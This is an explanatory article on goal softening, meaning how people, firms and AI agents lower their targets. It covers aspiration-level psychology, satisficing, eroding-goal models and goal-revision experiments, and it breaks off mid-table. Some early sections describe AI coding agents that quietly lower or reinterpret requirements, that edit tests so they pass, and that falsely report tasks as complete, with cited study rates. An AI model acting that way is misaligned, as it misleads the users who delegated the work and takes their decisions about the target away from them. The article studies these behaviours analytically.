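# When and why goal-directed systems lower their own targets

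## What it means to lower a target

When people, organizations or AI agents miss a target, they can work harder, look for another way to reach it, or change it. Goal softening is a general name for changing a target by lowering it, narrowing it, or interpreting it so that less is enough to meet it. Around 1930, psychologists began to study how people revise their targets, and in the 1960s organization theorists built the same process into their models of the firm. It has since appeared in language-model agents, which are language models that use tools in repeated steps to complete a task.

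Suppose a user asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software, to repair a program so that it meets ten requirements, and the agent returns a program that meets eight. At least five sequences of events could have led to that result.

| What the agent did | Its target at the end | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Kept trying for all ten and could not get the last two to work | All ten requirements | Plain failure |
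| Judged that eight would do, and stopped there | Eight requirements | Lowering |
| Read two requirements so loosely that the program counts as meeting them | Ten in wording, fewer in substance | Reinterpreting |
| Left the old program alone and wrote a simpler new one that happens to meet eight | A different, easier task | Substituting |
| Gave up on the task with eight requirements done | None | Abandoning |

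Lowering a target, in the strict sense, means replacing it with one that is easier to meet while continuing the same activity. Narrowing is similar, but the agent keeps the requirement and applies it to fewer cases, for example only to short files.

### Targets, aspiration levels and "good enough"

A target is the level or condition a system is trying to reach, whether the system or someone else set it. An aspiration level is the worst result that a decision-maker still counts as satisfactory. The two often coincide, but a student can aim for a mark of 90 and be content with 80. In the coding case, the instructions may still list ten requirements when the agent has begun to stop after meeting eight.

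The attainment discrepancy is performance minus the aspiration level in the same period. If the code meets eight requirements and the aspiration level is ten, the discrepancy is 8 − 10 = −2. Either meeting two more requirements or lowering the aspiration level to eight would bring it to zero, but lowering the level leaves the code unchanged.

This vocabulary comes from psychology. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, trace "level of aspiration" to a German term that Tamara Dembo used in 1931 and Kurt Lewin brought into English in 1935. Lewin (1942), in an essay collected in *Field Theory in Social Science*, defined it as the difficulty of the goal a person is striving for, which is closer to what "target" means above. Success tends to raise the level and failure to lower it, though not for everyone. Lewin reported that good students tend to aim slightly above their past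 achievement, while poor students often aim far too high or far too low for their ability. Lowering the goal was only one reaction to failure; others included rationalization, emotional outbursts, excessive persistence and quick surrender. *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization*, a field study, credits a 1944 chapter by Lewin, Dembo, Leon Festinger and Pauline Snedden Sears with the attainment discrepancy model, in which the next aspiration level depends on the last one and on how far performance was from it (later researchers wrote this as an equation).

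Herbert Simon carried the idea into economics. The standard theory of the time assumed that an agent maximizes, picking the option with the highest expected score. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw no evidence that people perform the necessary computations in choices of any complexity, and proposed a simpler rule. Someone selling a house might treat any price above $15,000 as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. This rule treats $16,000 and $25,000 alike, though a rational seller would prefer the higher price. Simon answered that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The rule also greatly reduces computation. For two chess positions, Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves allows about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. Searching for a good move instead of the best one cut the number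 of lines to examine to fewer than 100.

In a 1956 sequel, Simon named this way of choosing "satisficing", which means accepting an option that reaches the aspiration level instead of looking for the best one. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, he acknowledged its roots in the work of Lewin and others, and kept their observation that aspirations rise where good options are plentiful and fall where they are scarce. In the 1955 paper, if no option is satisfactory, a lower aspiration level "brings satisfactory solutions into existence", and the search can end. The alternative is to widen the set of options under consideration, and Simon described the more persistent organism as the one that relies more on widening the search and less on lowering the level. He declined to call persistence more rational in general, because the organism seldom knows what further search will require or yield.

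Satisficing differs from lowering a target, because a satisficer whose level stays at ten requirements keeps working until it has met all ten. How its behavior differs from a maximizer's depends on the level. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) shows this with bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs it does not know. If the aspiration level is halfway between the average payoffs of the best and second-best options, only the best one qualifies, and satisficing is the same as optimizing. If the level is higher than any option can deliver, the agent keeps exploring without settling on one. In the paper's simulations, adjusting an unattainable level in response to evidence reduced the agent's expected losses.

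Richard Cyert and James March applied these ideas to companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). On their account, as Luo and Shinkle (2024) summarize it, an organization bases its aspiration level on its past aspiration, its past performance, and the past performance of comparable organizations. When it falls short, it looks for remedies close to the problem. According to *Performance Feedback Theory*, a short guide to the research that grew out of the book, the firm searches more widely and considers a lower aspiration for the future only when this local search fails.

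### Where softening ends

An agent can fail to reach a target without lowering it. For example, an agent given ten requirements might spend its whole budget on the ninth and never get it to work, while still trying to meet all ten. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its taxonomy of 23 kinds of "delegation failure", built from a collection of 163,487 Reddit posts. The taxonomy excludes pure limits of ability, such as failing to solve a coding problem, but includes complaints about how an agent handled the work, such as exceeding the requested scope or falsely claiming to have completed an action.

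An agent can also exploit a flaw in the scoring, which is different from lowering its target. If it edits the tests so that all ten pass, it still aims for the full score but reaches it in a way the tests' author never intended. An agent that lowers its target settles for a worse result and may leave two tests visibly failing. Reinterpreting a requirement can be hard to distinguish from exploiting a flaw. If a loose reading happens to satisfy a weak test, the test result alone can't show whether the agent was trying to meet the requirement as it read it or just to pass the test.

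In a third case, the user lowers the target, not the agent. If the user writes halfway through the task that the last two of ten requirements can wait, the target becomes the first eight, and a program that meets those is a success.

People can substitute one goal for another without wanting to aim lower. In 1934–35 Simon studied Milwaukee's public recreation facilities, which the school board and the city's public works department ran jointly. The heads of the two agencies appeared to agree on the program's objectives but quarreled over how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. Nobody could measure what an extra dollar for either would contribute to the shared objective, so each administrator used a more immediate one. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space in a gray city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children played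 together with adult help. Simon calls this subgoal identification. When people cannot connect their actions to a goal, they judge decisions by a subordinate goal that they can connect to their actions. Self-interest can influence which subordinate goal they pick, but the process does not require it.

Psychologists disagree about how far lowering a target differs from giving up. Carver and Scheier (1998), in *Disengagement*, treat scaling back a goal as a limited form of quitting, since a person drops the first goal at the same time as taking up the lesser one. *A Meta-Analytic Review and Conceptual Model of Goal Adjustment* cites a 2021 review by Scobbie and colleagues that distinguishes between letting a goal go, setting a new one, and modifying an existing goal to make it more achievable. The distinction is useful to anyone who has delegated a task, because an agent that has quit stops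 producing work, while one that has lowered its target keeps working and may look as though nothing has changed.

### Whose target it is

The owner of a target is whoever has the right to change it. Simon's house seller owns the asking price. Simon suggests that a seller without good information about future offers will start high, watch what buyers offer, and lower or raise the acceptance price accordingly. Lowering it can be sensible, since holding out for a price that nobody will pay also has costs.

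Suppose an estate agent handles the sale, with instructions to accept nothing below $15,000, and takes $14,000 without asking. Whether to wait another month was the owner's decision, even though the agent may well have understood the market better, and it depended on things the agent may not have known, such as how badly the owner needed the money.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent has lowered a target, because delegation always gives it some discretion. Mittal and colleagues point out that people give AI agents short, under-specified instructions, so the agent has to work out what the task involves, which actions to take and how to report them. If a user asks for a "fast" program without giving a number, the agent must supply a standard, and there is no definite target to lower. Explicit requirements are different, because the user defines the task, grants the authority and bears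 the consequences. In the same researchers' study of 73 experienced users, the failures that participants rated as most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. Those are perceptions, not measured detection rates, but they fit the concern that users can't restore a target if they don't know it has changed.

Assigned targets sometimes should be revised too. Two of the ten requirements may contradict each other, or cost more than the user is willing to pay. An agent that delivers the other eight and explains why those two are missing lets the user decide whether to accept the lower target, while one that reports the job as done makes that decision without the user.

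### Three tests

We can tell these cases apart by asking whether the system represented the original target, whether it moved to an easier one, and whether it reported the move.

The first test matters because a system cannot lower a target that never guided it. An agent that misses two requirements in a long prompt has overlooked them rather than lowered its target. Researchers can record a person's target in advance. *A Review of Procedural Variations in Level of Aspiration Studies* surveys experiments in which subjects stated how well they would do next or chose the difficulty of their next task. With a language-model agent, a requirement's presence in the prompt shows only that the agent had access to it. Altering the requirement and checking whether the agent's behavior changes gives better evidence that it guided the agent. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) compares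 five models on full and corrupted versions of tasks, with and without a chance to ask for clarification, over 6,750 episodes. In some failures, the agent gave a final answer without asking for the missing sorting rule, but chose a different box from the one it had chosen with the full task. The changed choice suggests that the rule had been guiding the agent.

An agent can also keep its target but miss it because something else competes with it. In an experiment from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent succeeded every time when it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When there was a key but no door to open, the task was easier, yet the agent succeeded only 71.4% of the time, less often than in a control with no key. The researchers conjecture that the agent had learned in training to associate keys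 with progress in games, and that this association interfered with the goal in the prompt. The success rate alone would not show whether this had happened or the agent had lowered its target.

The second test requires evidence of both the original target and a later, easier one. This evidence can come from a person's successive statements or an organization's successive recorded targets. For AI agents, the most direct source is written reasoning. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, describe an agent that considered a design that met a requirement, then committed to another that it called "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". They name this pattern specification satisficing. The finished code failed two of 69 tests, which establishes the shortfall, and the reasoning shows that the agent had considered a compliant design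 before choosing the other. Without such reasoning, it is harder to tell whether an agent lowered its target or failed to meet it, but evidence that it could have met the original requirement at least counts against plain failure.

The third test requires both the system's report and an independent check of the work, because the report can be false. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) measures how often agents report a task as complete when it is not. When the experimenters withdrew a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, the rate of false completion reports rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine deployments, although the true state of the task was the same. A false report does not prove that the system lowered its target. An agent that tries to meet ten requirements to the end, meets eight and claims ten has kept its target, failed to reach it and misreported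 the result.

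## Formal models of targets that follow performance

The simplest model of a changing target moves it part of the way toward the latest result. If A(t) is the target in period t and P(t) is performance in that period, the next target is

A(t+1) = A(t) + a(P(t) − A(t))

The expression in brackets is the attainment discrepancy, and *a*, which is between 0 and 1, is the speed of adjustment. Most of these models don't distinguish the target from the aspiration level, so A stands for both.

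Suppose a = 0.25 and a sales team with a target of 100 sells 80. The next target is 100 + 0.25 × (80 − 100) = 95. If the team sells 80 again, the target drops to 91.25, and after a third period at 80 it drops to about 88.4. Each period removes a quarter of the remaining gap, so the target approaches 80. If the team had sold 120 in the first period, its target would have risen to 105. The target never moves if a = 0 and always equals the last result if a = 1.

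The rule gives older results less weight. With *a* = 0.25, the latest result gets 25% of the weight in the new target, the one before it 18.75%, the one before that about 14%, and so on. When *a* is small, a team's good years affect its target for a long time.

Two further terms make the rule more realistic. One is a constant, *c*, for optimism, which would suit the good students in Lewin's account, who aimed slightly above their past achievement. With c = 1 and steady sales of 80, the target stops falling at 84, where the upward push of 1 cancels the downward adjustment of 0.25 × 4. In general the target settles c/a above performance. The other term compares the team with others. If Q(t) is the average performance of comparable teams and *s* is the strength of the comparison, the full rule is

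A(t+1) = A(t) + a(P(t) − A(t)) + s(Q(t) − A(t)) + c

If the team sells 80, the others sell 100, s is also 0.25 and the constant c is zero, the target settles at 90. Without the constant, the new target is a weighted average of the old target, the team's result and the others' result, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 in this example. Luo and Shinkle attribute this additive form to Cyert and March. *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization* instead uses the difference between a unit's performance and that of comparable units as its comparison term, but rearranging the terms turns one version into the other. Researchers have estimated such weights from organizations' records.

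Some models base the goal on expected performance instead of the last result. In *A formal model of goal revision in approach and avoidance contexts*, Gee, Neal and Vancouver (2018) assume that people update this expectation as they go and aim above or below it depending on their attitude to risk. Under this model, someone who scored 80 but is learning fast might expect 90 next time and so lower the goal less than the basic rule predicts.

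### When performance also follows the target

The models so far assume that the target does not affect performance. In practice, people usually work harder when they are further behind. Ballard, Palada and colleagues (2019) describe two nested feedback loops in *An integrated approach to testing dynamic, multilevel theory*. While someone is working toward a goal, a larger gap between goal and performance leads them to work harder. Between attempts, they raise or lower the goal based on the result. Both loops shrink the gap, the first by raising performance and the second by moving the goal.

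To put the two together, let performance improve by a fraction *b* of the gap in each period, and lose a fixed amount *d* as skills fade or equipment wears out:

P(t+1) = P(t) + b(A(t) − P(t)) − d

The target follows the basic rule, without optimism or comparison. Call the gap G = A − P. In each period, lowering the target takes aG off the gap, improvement takes bG off it, and the loss adds d. The next gap is therefore (1 − a − b)G + d. It stops changing when (a + b)G = d, which gives a steady gap of

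G = d/(a + b)

At this steady gap, the target and performance keep falling at the same rate, and the equations set no lower limit on either. In each period, the target falls by aG, or ad/(a + b). Performance gains bG and loses d, a net fall of ad/(a + b).

With d = 2, b = 0.4 and a = 0.1, the steady gap is 2/0.5 = 4, and the target and performance both fall by 0.4 per period. If the target never moves (a = 0), the steady gap is 2/0.4 = 5, and improvement replaces the loss, so performance stays constant. Both cases in the table start from a target of 100 and performance of 95.

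| Period | Adjusting target | Performance | Gap | Fixed target | Performance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 | 5 | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| 10 | 95.8 | 91.8 | 4 | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| 50 | 79.8 | 75.8 | 4 | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| 100 | 59.8 | 55.8 | 4 | 100 | 95 | 5 |

The adjusting system's performance falls by more than 40%, but a manager who looked only at the gap would prefer it, because it is closer to its target in every row after the first.

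The endless fall depends on the assumption that only the gap prompts effort. If people foresee the loss and routinely make up for it, d drops out of the equation for the gap. The target and performance then meet somewhere between their starting points and stay there, so lowering the target does some damage only once. The fall would also slow if the loss shrank along with performance, for example because a skilled team has more to forget than an unskilled one.

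### Eroding goals

System dynamics, a field that models organizations and societies as sets of feedback loops, calls this pattern "eroding goals" or "drift to low performance". Meadows (1991), a systems analyst, described it in a newspaper column that contrasted cleaning up polluted American beaches with a proposal to standardize the rules for closing them. On her account, people act on a problem when they notice a gap between what they have and what they are aiming for. In a drift to low performance, the gap closes because the goal slips. She gave the example of her own jogging goal, which fell from six miles to four, then two, and finally none. Her remedy was "Hold goals absolute", which in the equations means setting *a* to zero.

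Her book *Thinking in Systems* adds that people dismiss their best results as flukes and remember the worst, so the target follows a performance that is lower than the real one. Suppose there is no loss (d = 0), but the target follows a remembered performance 5 points below the actual one, and people ease off when they are ahead of target. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.4 as before, the target settles 1 point below performance and both again fall by 0.4 per period. Performance beats the target in every period of the decline, so a report on targets met would not reveal the decline.

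The book's second remedy is to let the standard follow the best past results instead of the worst. The same loop can then pull performance up. The optimism constant has a similar effect. In the example with a loss of 2, a constant of 0.5 per period is just enough to stop the fall, and a larger one makes both the target and performance rise without limit. No real system could keep rising for long, but the calculation shows that a target can follow performance without eroding if the upward push is strong enough.

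Lowering a target is also tempting because it works at once. The Systems Thinker's *Introducing the Systems Archetypes* notes that corrective action takes money and attention, works only after a delay, might fail, and may start an argument over blame. In its example, a company that makes potato snacks cuts costs by speeding up its production lines and changing how it cooks and stores the food. When sales slip over the following years, managers assume that people are losing interest in fried food. Consumer research eventually shows that the taste and texture have got worse, and that quality first fell below the company's standard more than ten years earlier, although the managers had never decided to accept lower quality.

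In *A Comprehensive Model of Goal Dynamics in Organizations*, Barlas and Yasarcan built a more detailed simulation of this process. A company announces a goal for an improvement program, and the staff accept it at first. Their private goal then drifts toward a running average of their past performance. If they ignore the announced goal after the start, their private goal sinks to a low level and the program fails. If they give equal weight to the announced goal and their own record, both their private goal and performance sink at first, then recover and approach the announced goal. They recover fully because the staff in this model estimate the loss and make up for it as well as closing the gap.

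### Goals that are too high for the time available

That result seems to favor Meadows's advice, since a fixed announced goal pulls everything back up. But the advice worked less well when Barlas and Yasarcan added a deadline. The program lasts 200 days, and performance starts at 100 and can rise by at most 5 points a day after losses. Motivation begins to drop when the remaining work would take more than about 70% of the remaining time at full effort. As motivation drops, the staff work less and pay less attention to the announced goal.

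A goal of 1,000 requires (1,000 − 100)/5 = 180 days of full effort, or 90% of the time available, so it was possible in theory. In the simulation, however, performance recovered from an early dip, improved for a while, and then collapsed as the deadline made the goal look hopeless. A goal of 750 requires 130 days, or 65% of the time. Performance reached 750 and stayed there, a better result than the higher goal produced.

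In a further version, the staff also judge their progress over a 12-day horizon, which makes them easier to discourage. They now gave up on fixed goals of 600 and 450 but succeeded with 400. Barlas and Yasarcan compared these fixed goals with a policy in which managers start from a goal of 900, lower it until performance begins to improve, and then raise it as the trend allows. Under this policy, performance reached about 500 in 200 days, 750 in 350 days, and the ideal level of 1,000 in 500 days.

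The policy sets the minimum acceptable goal at current performance plus half a point for each day in the planning horizon, which is at most 90 days. With the full horizon, the goal is always at least 45 points above current performance. Managers can therefore lower the goal substantially without letting it fall to the level staff are already achieving. These results come from simulations with assumed parameters, and the researchers tested the policy in the same model they designed it for. The simulations show that a fixed goal can do worse than an adjustable one when discouragement is strong, but they don't show how often this condition occurs in real programs.

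### A target that no option can reach

The bandit model of Shinriki and colleagues makes a case for lowering targets that doesn't depend on morale. Its agent chooses among the options by a rule called Risk-sensitive Satisficing. For each option, the rule computes

score = share of past trials × (average reward so far − target)

and the agent takes the option with the highest score. If an option's average is above the target, a larger share of trials raises its score, so the agent sticks with what it knows to be satisfactory. If every option is below the target, all the scores are negative. A small share then makes the shortfall count for less, so the agent turns to options it has rarely tried. This is a sensible way to search as long as something better may still turn up.

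Suppose the agent has tried option X 80 times with an average reward of 0.6, and option Y 20 times with an average of 0.3. With a target of 1.0, the scores are

- X: 0.8 × (0.6 − 1.0) = −0.32
- Y: 0.2 × (0.3 − 1.0) = −0.14

and the agent picks Y, the worse option. With a target of 0.5, the scores are

- X: 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.08
- Y: 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.04

and it picks X. The switch happens at a target of 0.7, where the two scores are equal. The target therefore doesn't have to fall to a level that X can reach, only far enough that X's long record no longer counts so heavily against it.

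With the target fixed at 1.0, the agent never stops returning to Y. If the observed averages are the true ones, the scores balance when X gets about 64% of the trials and Y about 36%. Each trial of Y yields 0.3 less than a trial of X, so the agent loses about 0.11 per trial on average, and its total loss grows linearly with the number of trials.

Shinriki and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger simulation, with eight options whose success rates were random numbers between 0 and 1. They measured regret, the total difference between the expected reward of the best option and that of the options the agent chose, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. With the target fixed at 1.0, regret grew linearly. An agent that could adjust its target had lower regret than both the fixed-target agent and SAT-UCB+, a competing satisficing method.

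To adjust its target, the agent first finds the option with the best observed average, here X at 0.6. It then calculates how consistent each other option's results are with that option being at least as good. For Y, this value is e<sup>−nD</sup>, where n is the number of trials of Y and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly a success rate of 0.6 fits results that average 0.3. With 20 trials, the value is about 0.025, which the method converts into a target of about 0.61, and the agent picks X. With only 10 trials of Y and the same average, the value is about 0.16 and the target about 0.66, and the agent tries Y again because it has too little evidence to rule it out. With several other options, the method uses the highest target that any of them yields, capped at the original target.

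Unlike the basic adjustment rule, this one always keeps the adjusted target above the best average observed so far and recalculates it from the original 1.0 at every step. A run of bad luck can lower the target for a time, but the next reduction does not start from that lowered target.

A proof puts a finite limit on the regret of Risk-sensitive Satisficing, but only if the target is fixed between the average payoffs of the best and second-best options. If an option's score is multiplied by the total number of trials, each new trial of that option changes the product by the reward minus the target. With the target between those two averages, the product tends to rise for the best option and fall for all the others, so the agent eventually leaves any inferior option. The proof does not cover the version with an adjustable target, because moving the target also changes these products. The only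 evidence for adjustment is therefore the simulation, in which each reward was either a success or a failure and the success rates never changed.

### Targets in a changing environment

When payoffs change, a good option may not stay good for long, so a long search for it is less worthwhile. Similarly, in economists' models of job search, a worker should accept a lower wage if layoffs are more frequent. In *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations*, Denrell, Zeijen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this still holds when people judge themselves against one another.

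In one model, many people in a company each use one of a very large number of alternatives, such as product designs. Every alternative has a payoff between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. In each period, each payoff has a probability *q* of changing to a new random value; the researchers call this turbulence. Everyone has the same target payoff. People whose last payoff met the target keep their alternative, and the others switch to a random one. The aim is to find the target that gives the highest average payoff in the long run.

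If the target is an absolute payoff, the best level is 1/(1 + √q), which falls as turbulence rises. If the target is a multiple of the group's average, the best multiple is always 1. If the target is a rank, expressed as the share of the group to outperform, the best share is 1 − 1/(1 + √q), which rises with turbulence.

| Chance that a payoff changes in a period | Best absolute target | Best multiple of the average | Best share of the group to outperform |
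|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | 1 | 9% |
| 4% | 0.83 | 1 | 17% |
| 25% | 0.67 | 1 | 33% |

All three kinds of target yield the same average payoff when set at their best levels, and this payoff equals the best absolute target. That explains the constant in the middle column. When turbulence rises, the group's average falls, and a target of "at least average" falls with it by the right amount, so nobody has to estimate how turbulent the environment is.

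The best rank target rises for a different reason. In a stable environment, only the worst performer needs to search. Once that person finds something better, someone else becomes the worst and begins to search, so the standard gradually rises while almost everyone keeps a good payoff. But with 100 people and a 10% chance of change, about ten people get a new payoff in each period, and around five of them end up below 0.5, the average result of a random switch. All five should search, but if the target were only to beat the worst performer, just one of them would.

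In this model, setting the target too high can reduce the average payoff more than setting it too low. At a 25% chance of change, the best absolute target is 0.67, which yields an average payoff of 0.67. According to the researchers' formula, a target of 0.5 still yields 0.65. A target of 0.95 yields only 0.56, little better than choosing at random, because people with such a high target keep discarding good alternatives.

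Denrell and colleagues found that the results for absolute and average-based targets hold for any continuous distribution of payoffs. The result for ranks reverses for some distributions in which extremely high payoffs are fairly common, since a few very high payoffs can make up for a lot of searching. The targets in their model stay fixed over time, so the model compares environments and does not describe anyone lowering a target after a disappointment. They report that in earlier models with moving targets, performance was better when targets adjusted more slowly and when they were based on others' results instead of one's own past. A target that has risen with a person's own results can make even a good alternative seem disappointing, which leads to needless search.

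In these models a search can jump anywhere, but Zeijen, Romagnoli and Marengo (2025), in *Signposts for Problemistic Search*, simulated firms that can change only one feature at a time, where the value of each feature depends on others. Such a firm may have to get worse before it can improve. Each firm has an aspiration level, above which it stops searching, and a survival point, below which it refuses to go, both defined by rank among its peers. When all firms had the same two levels, the aspiration level mattered most in the short run and the survival point in the long run. The best long-run results came from combining a very low survival point with any aspiration above roughly the 40th percentile, which let a firm accept a temporary decline without giving up its aim. When firms with different levels competed and poor performers risked elimination, moderate levels did best, with firms aspiring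 to the top quarter and refusing to enter the bottom quarter.

### Telling adjustment from erosion

The Systems Thinker calls distinguishing legitimate adjustment from erosion the key challenge, but gives no test for it. Judging by the models, the most important of several conditions is whether performance depends on the target. In the bandit task, the success rates are the same whatever the agent aims for, so a long record of 0.6 is good evidence that a target of 1.0 is out of reach. In the eroding-goals model, people try less when the target is lower, so poor performance may be a result of earlier reductions, in which case it is not independent evidence for another one.

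The outcome also depends on whether something outside the loop holds the target up. Suppose that the target in the eroding-goals example also moves toward a fixed standard of 100, closing a fraction *k* of the distance in each period. For any *k* above zero, the target eventually stops falling, because the pull toward the standard gets stronger as the target sinks. It settles ad/(bk) below the standard. With *k* = 0.1, the target settles at 95 and performance at 90. With *k* = 0.01, the target settles at 50 and performance at 45, so a standard that people barely take into account still allows a serious decline, although it prevents collapse.

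Other people's results can serve as the outside standard only if those people are not lowering their own targets in the same way. If every team in the example adds a comparison of strength 0.1 and all decline together, the comparison term adds to the speed of adjustment, and the fall increases from 0.4 to about 0.67 per period.

It also matters whether the lowered target stays above current performance. In Barlas and Yasarcan's policy, the minimum acceptable goal does, so there is always a reason to improve, and the goal rises again when performance does. If a target falls to the level of current performance, that reason disappears, and if people then accept further losses, the next reduction will start from a lower point.

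None of these models includes a penalty for reconsidering a target, which the bandit agent does at every step. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, by Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, reviews reasons why sticking to a goal can help even when it looks irrational in a single task. A settled goal saves the effort of comparing alternatives repeatedly, protects a considered decision from momentary temptation, and provides motivation when the real benefit is distant or abstract. Other people may also have made plans that depend on it. These are reasons to review a target at set times or after substantial new evidence, rather than after every bad result.

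Where the consequences are acceptable, holding the target still for a while can help show whether the falling target is lowering performance. In the eroding-goals example, freezing the target stops the decline, and performance settles 5 points below the frozen target. In the bandit task, holding the target at 1.0 does not change any success rate and only adds to the losses. The trial has to be short enough to avoid the discouragement in Barlas and Yasarcan's model, where holding an impossible goal until the deadline also ends in decline.

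## Experiments on people who revise their own goals

The adjustment models assume that people who miss a goal aim lower next time, but two psychological theories disagree about whether they do. Suppose a student wants to summarize 70 pages of a textbook in ten days. She plans seven pages a day but manages only four on the first. Control theory, which Carver and Scheier helped develop, predicts that she will plan more than seven for the next day, because people monitor their progress toward an overall goal and work harder when it is too slow. They may also lower the overall goal, but only gradually, after repeated failures. Albert Bandura's social cognitive theory predicts that she will plan fewer than seven. It emphasizes self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can succeed at a task. Success raises self-efficacy and encourages people to set a harder goal, while failure does the opposite.

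Theobald, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How (much) do people revise their goals after success and failure?*, compared these predictions with earlier findings. Their database search returned 593 articles. They kept studies in which healthy participants could revise a goal for a specific task at least once, and excluded those about competing goals or giving up. *Revising Career Goals on LinkedIn*, a study of career goals and social comparison, gives the final count as 28 articles reporting 37 studies, published between 1940 and 2022.

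People generally raised or kept their goals after success and lowered them after failure, as social cognitive theory predicts. To measure how closely revision followed the gap between performance and goal, Theobald and colleagues combined 29 correlations from the 21 studies that had measured both on a continuous scale. The average correlation was .51, with a 95% confidence interval from .40 to .61. It was significantly weaker after failure, averaging .43 in the seven estimates that covered only failure and .54 in the five that covered only success. The researchers found no sign that journals had favored studies with larger effects.

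A correlation of .51 doesn't measure the speed of adjustment in the basic equation. If everyone moved their goal by exactly a tenth of the gap, the correlation would be 1, even though the goals would hardly move. So we can't use the lower correlation after failure to work out how much smaller the reductions were.

Theobald and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation may also be too high because the old goal appears in both measures. The gap is performance minus the old goal, and the revision is the new goal minus the old goal. If the old goal, the performance and the new goal were three unrelated random numbers with the same spread, the gap and the revision would still have a correlation of .50. Someone who happens to set an unusually high goal will probably miss it and set a lower one next time, even if they learn nothing from the failure.

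Experiments that control the feedback avoid this problem. In one experiment included in the meta-analysis, Tolli and Schmidt had people solve anagrams and gave them either positive or negative feedback. Positive feedback raised their self-efficacy and then their goals, and negative feedback lowered both. Compared with the correlation, this is better evidence that failure itself leads people to aim lower.

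### When people keep or raise a goal they have missed

The general pattern has exceptions, but few studies have tested any one explanation for them.

| Factor | What happened after failure | Evidence in the meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| High self-efficacy | People lowered the goal less | Two of the four studies that tested this |
| Important goal | People lowered it less, and some raised it | One study |
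| Task that people value for its own sake | People lowered the goal less | One series of experiments |
| Deadline close | People were more likely to lower the goal | Three studies, one with only 25 participants |
| Repeated failure | More people lowered the goal | One study of repeated tests |
| Subgoals that add up to a fixed total | Some people raised the next subgoal | One study |
| Strong commitment to the goal | No detectable difference | Two studies |

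The fixed total may explain why the two theories disagree. After summarizing four pages on the first day, the student has 66 left for nine days, so she needs to average about 7.3 a day. If she lowers her daily goal to four, she will have finished only 40 pages by the deadline. Someone who plans to learn 30 French words a day and manages 20 has no total to reach, and can lower the daily goal to 20 without creating a backlog. Most of the studies in the meta-analysis used goals without a fixed total, which favors social cognitive theory.

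In a 1982 study by Campion and Lord, students set goals for their midterm exams and their course grade. Some who missed their midterm goal set a higher one for the next exam. Students usually lowered their course grade goal only after repeated failures. An observer who saw only the midterm goals could therefore think a student was becoming more ambitious even while the student was lowering the course grade goal.

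In the deadline studies, athletes who missed a goal were more likely to lower it in the second half of the season than in the first. With little time left to improve, they had less reason to believe they could still reach it, like the staff in Barlas and Yasarcan's simulation.

The evidence on valued tasks comes from Wang and Mukhopadhyay, who compared activities such as exercising and saving money with solving anagrams. According to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2012), they modified an older model in which people check their progress, act and check again until they are done. Their version lets people change the goal as well as the pace.

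Most researchers measured these factors with questionnaires instead of changing them experimentally. People who consider a goal important may differ in other ways from those who don't, so the table mostly shows which people lower their goals, and only rarely what would stop them.

### Goals as reference points

Economists treat a goal as a reference point to explain both why goals produce effort and why people are tempted to lower them. People judge a result by its distance from the goal, and a shortfall hurts more than an equal surplus pleases. Suppose each unit below the goal subtracts 2 points of satisfaction and each unit above it adds 1. With a goal of 100, improving from 80 to 81 is worth 2 points, while improving from 100 to 101 is worth 1. A person below the goal therefore has more reason to keep working than someone who has reached it.

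Suppose someone has a goal of 100 but expects to reach only 80. If each unit of shortfall hurts by 2 points, missing the goal means a 40-point loss. Lowering the goal to 80 avoids that loss, but giving up the original goal may hurt too. If it hurts half as much, at 1 point per unit, the person loses 20 points instead of 40. Kaiser, Koch and Nafziger (2024), in *Does goal revision undermine self-regulation through goals?*, likewise assume in their model that lowering a goal may hurt less than falling short of it. Under this assumption, a goal can be so high that people lower it, even though it would motivate them if they kept it.

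Marathon results show the effect of reference points. In *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2014) analyzed more than 9.5 million finishing times. They found that 51.4% more runners finished in the minute just under three hours than in the minute just over, with similar clusters before other round times. If runners valued every minute equally, the number of finishers would change smoothly from one minute to the next. Qualifying times for the Boston Marathon and official pacesetters did not explain the clusters. Over the last 2.195 kilometers, runners on pace to finish just ahead of a round time were more likely to speed up and less likely to slow down.

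The same study found that runners who realize they can't reach their first target may adopt a slower round number. A runner who can no longer finish in three hours might aim for three and a half, and then work to stay on pace for it. These goals drop in steps, unlike the target in the basic equation.

Runners may also lower their goals before the race. Sackett, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving Consumer Performance By Merely Eliciting Goals*, found that experienced marathoners who were asked about their goals finished 6.75 minutes faster than a control group. They suggest that being asked made runners lower their goals less as the race approached. But Kaiser and colleagues point out that an earlier report of this research did not test whether runners revised their goals, and they designed their own experiment to observe revision directly.

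### Early goals that people can revise

The participants in that experiment counted zeros in tables of zeros and ones, which the researchers chose because it is tedious. They worked online and could stop whenever they liked, and the pay per table fell as they completed more. Some set a goal five days ahead, some just before starting, and some did both. The researchers recruited only men because the budget limited the sample and earlier studies had found that goals affected women less. In all, 326 men reached the main task.

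| Treatment | Participants | Average goal five days ahead | Average goal just before | Goal on screen during work | Average tables completed |
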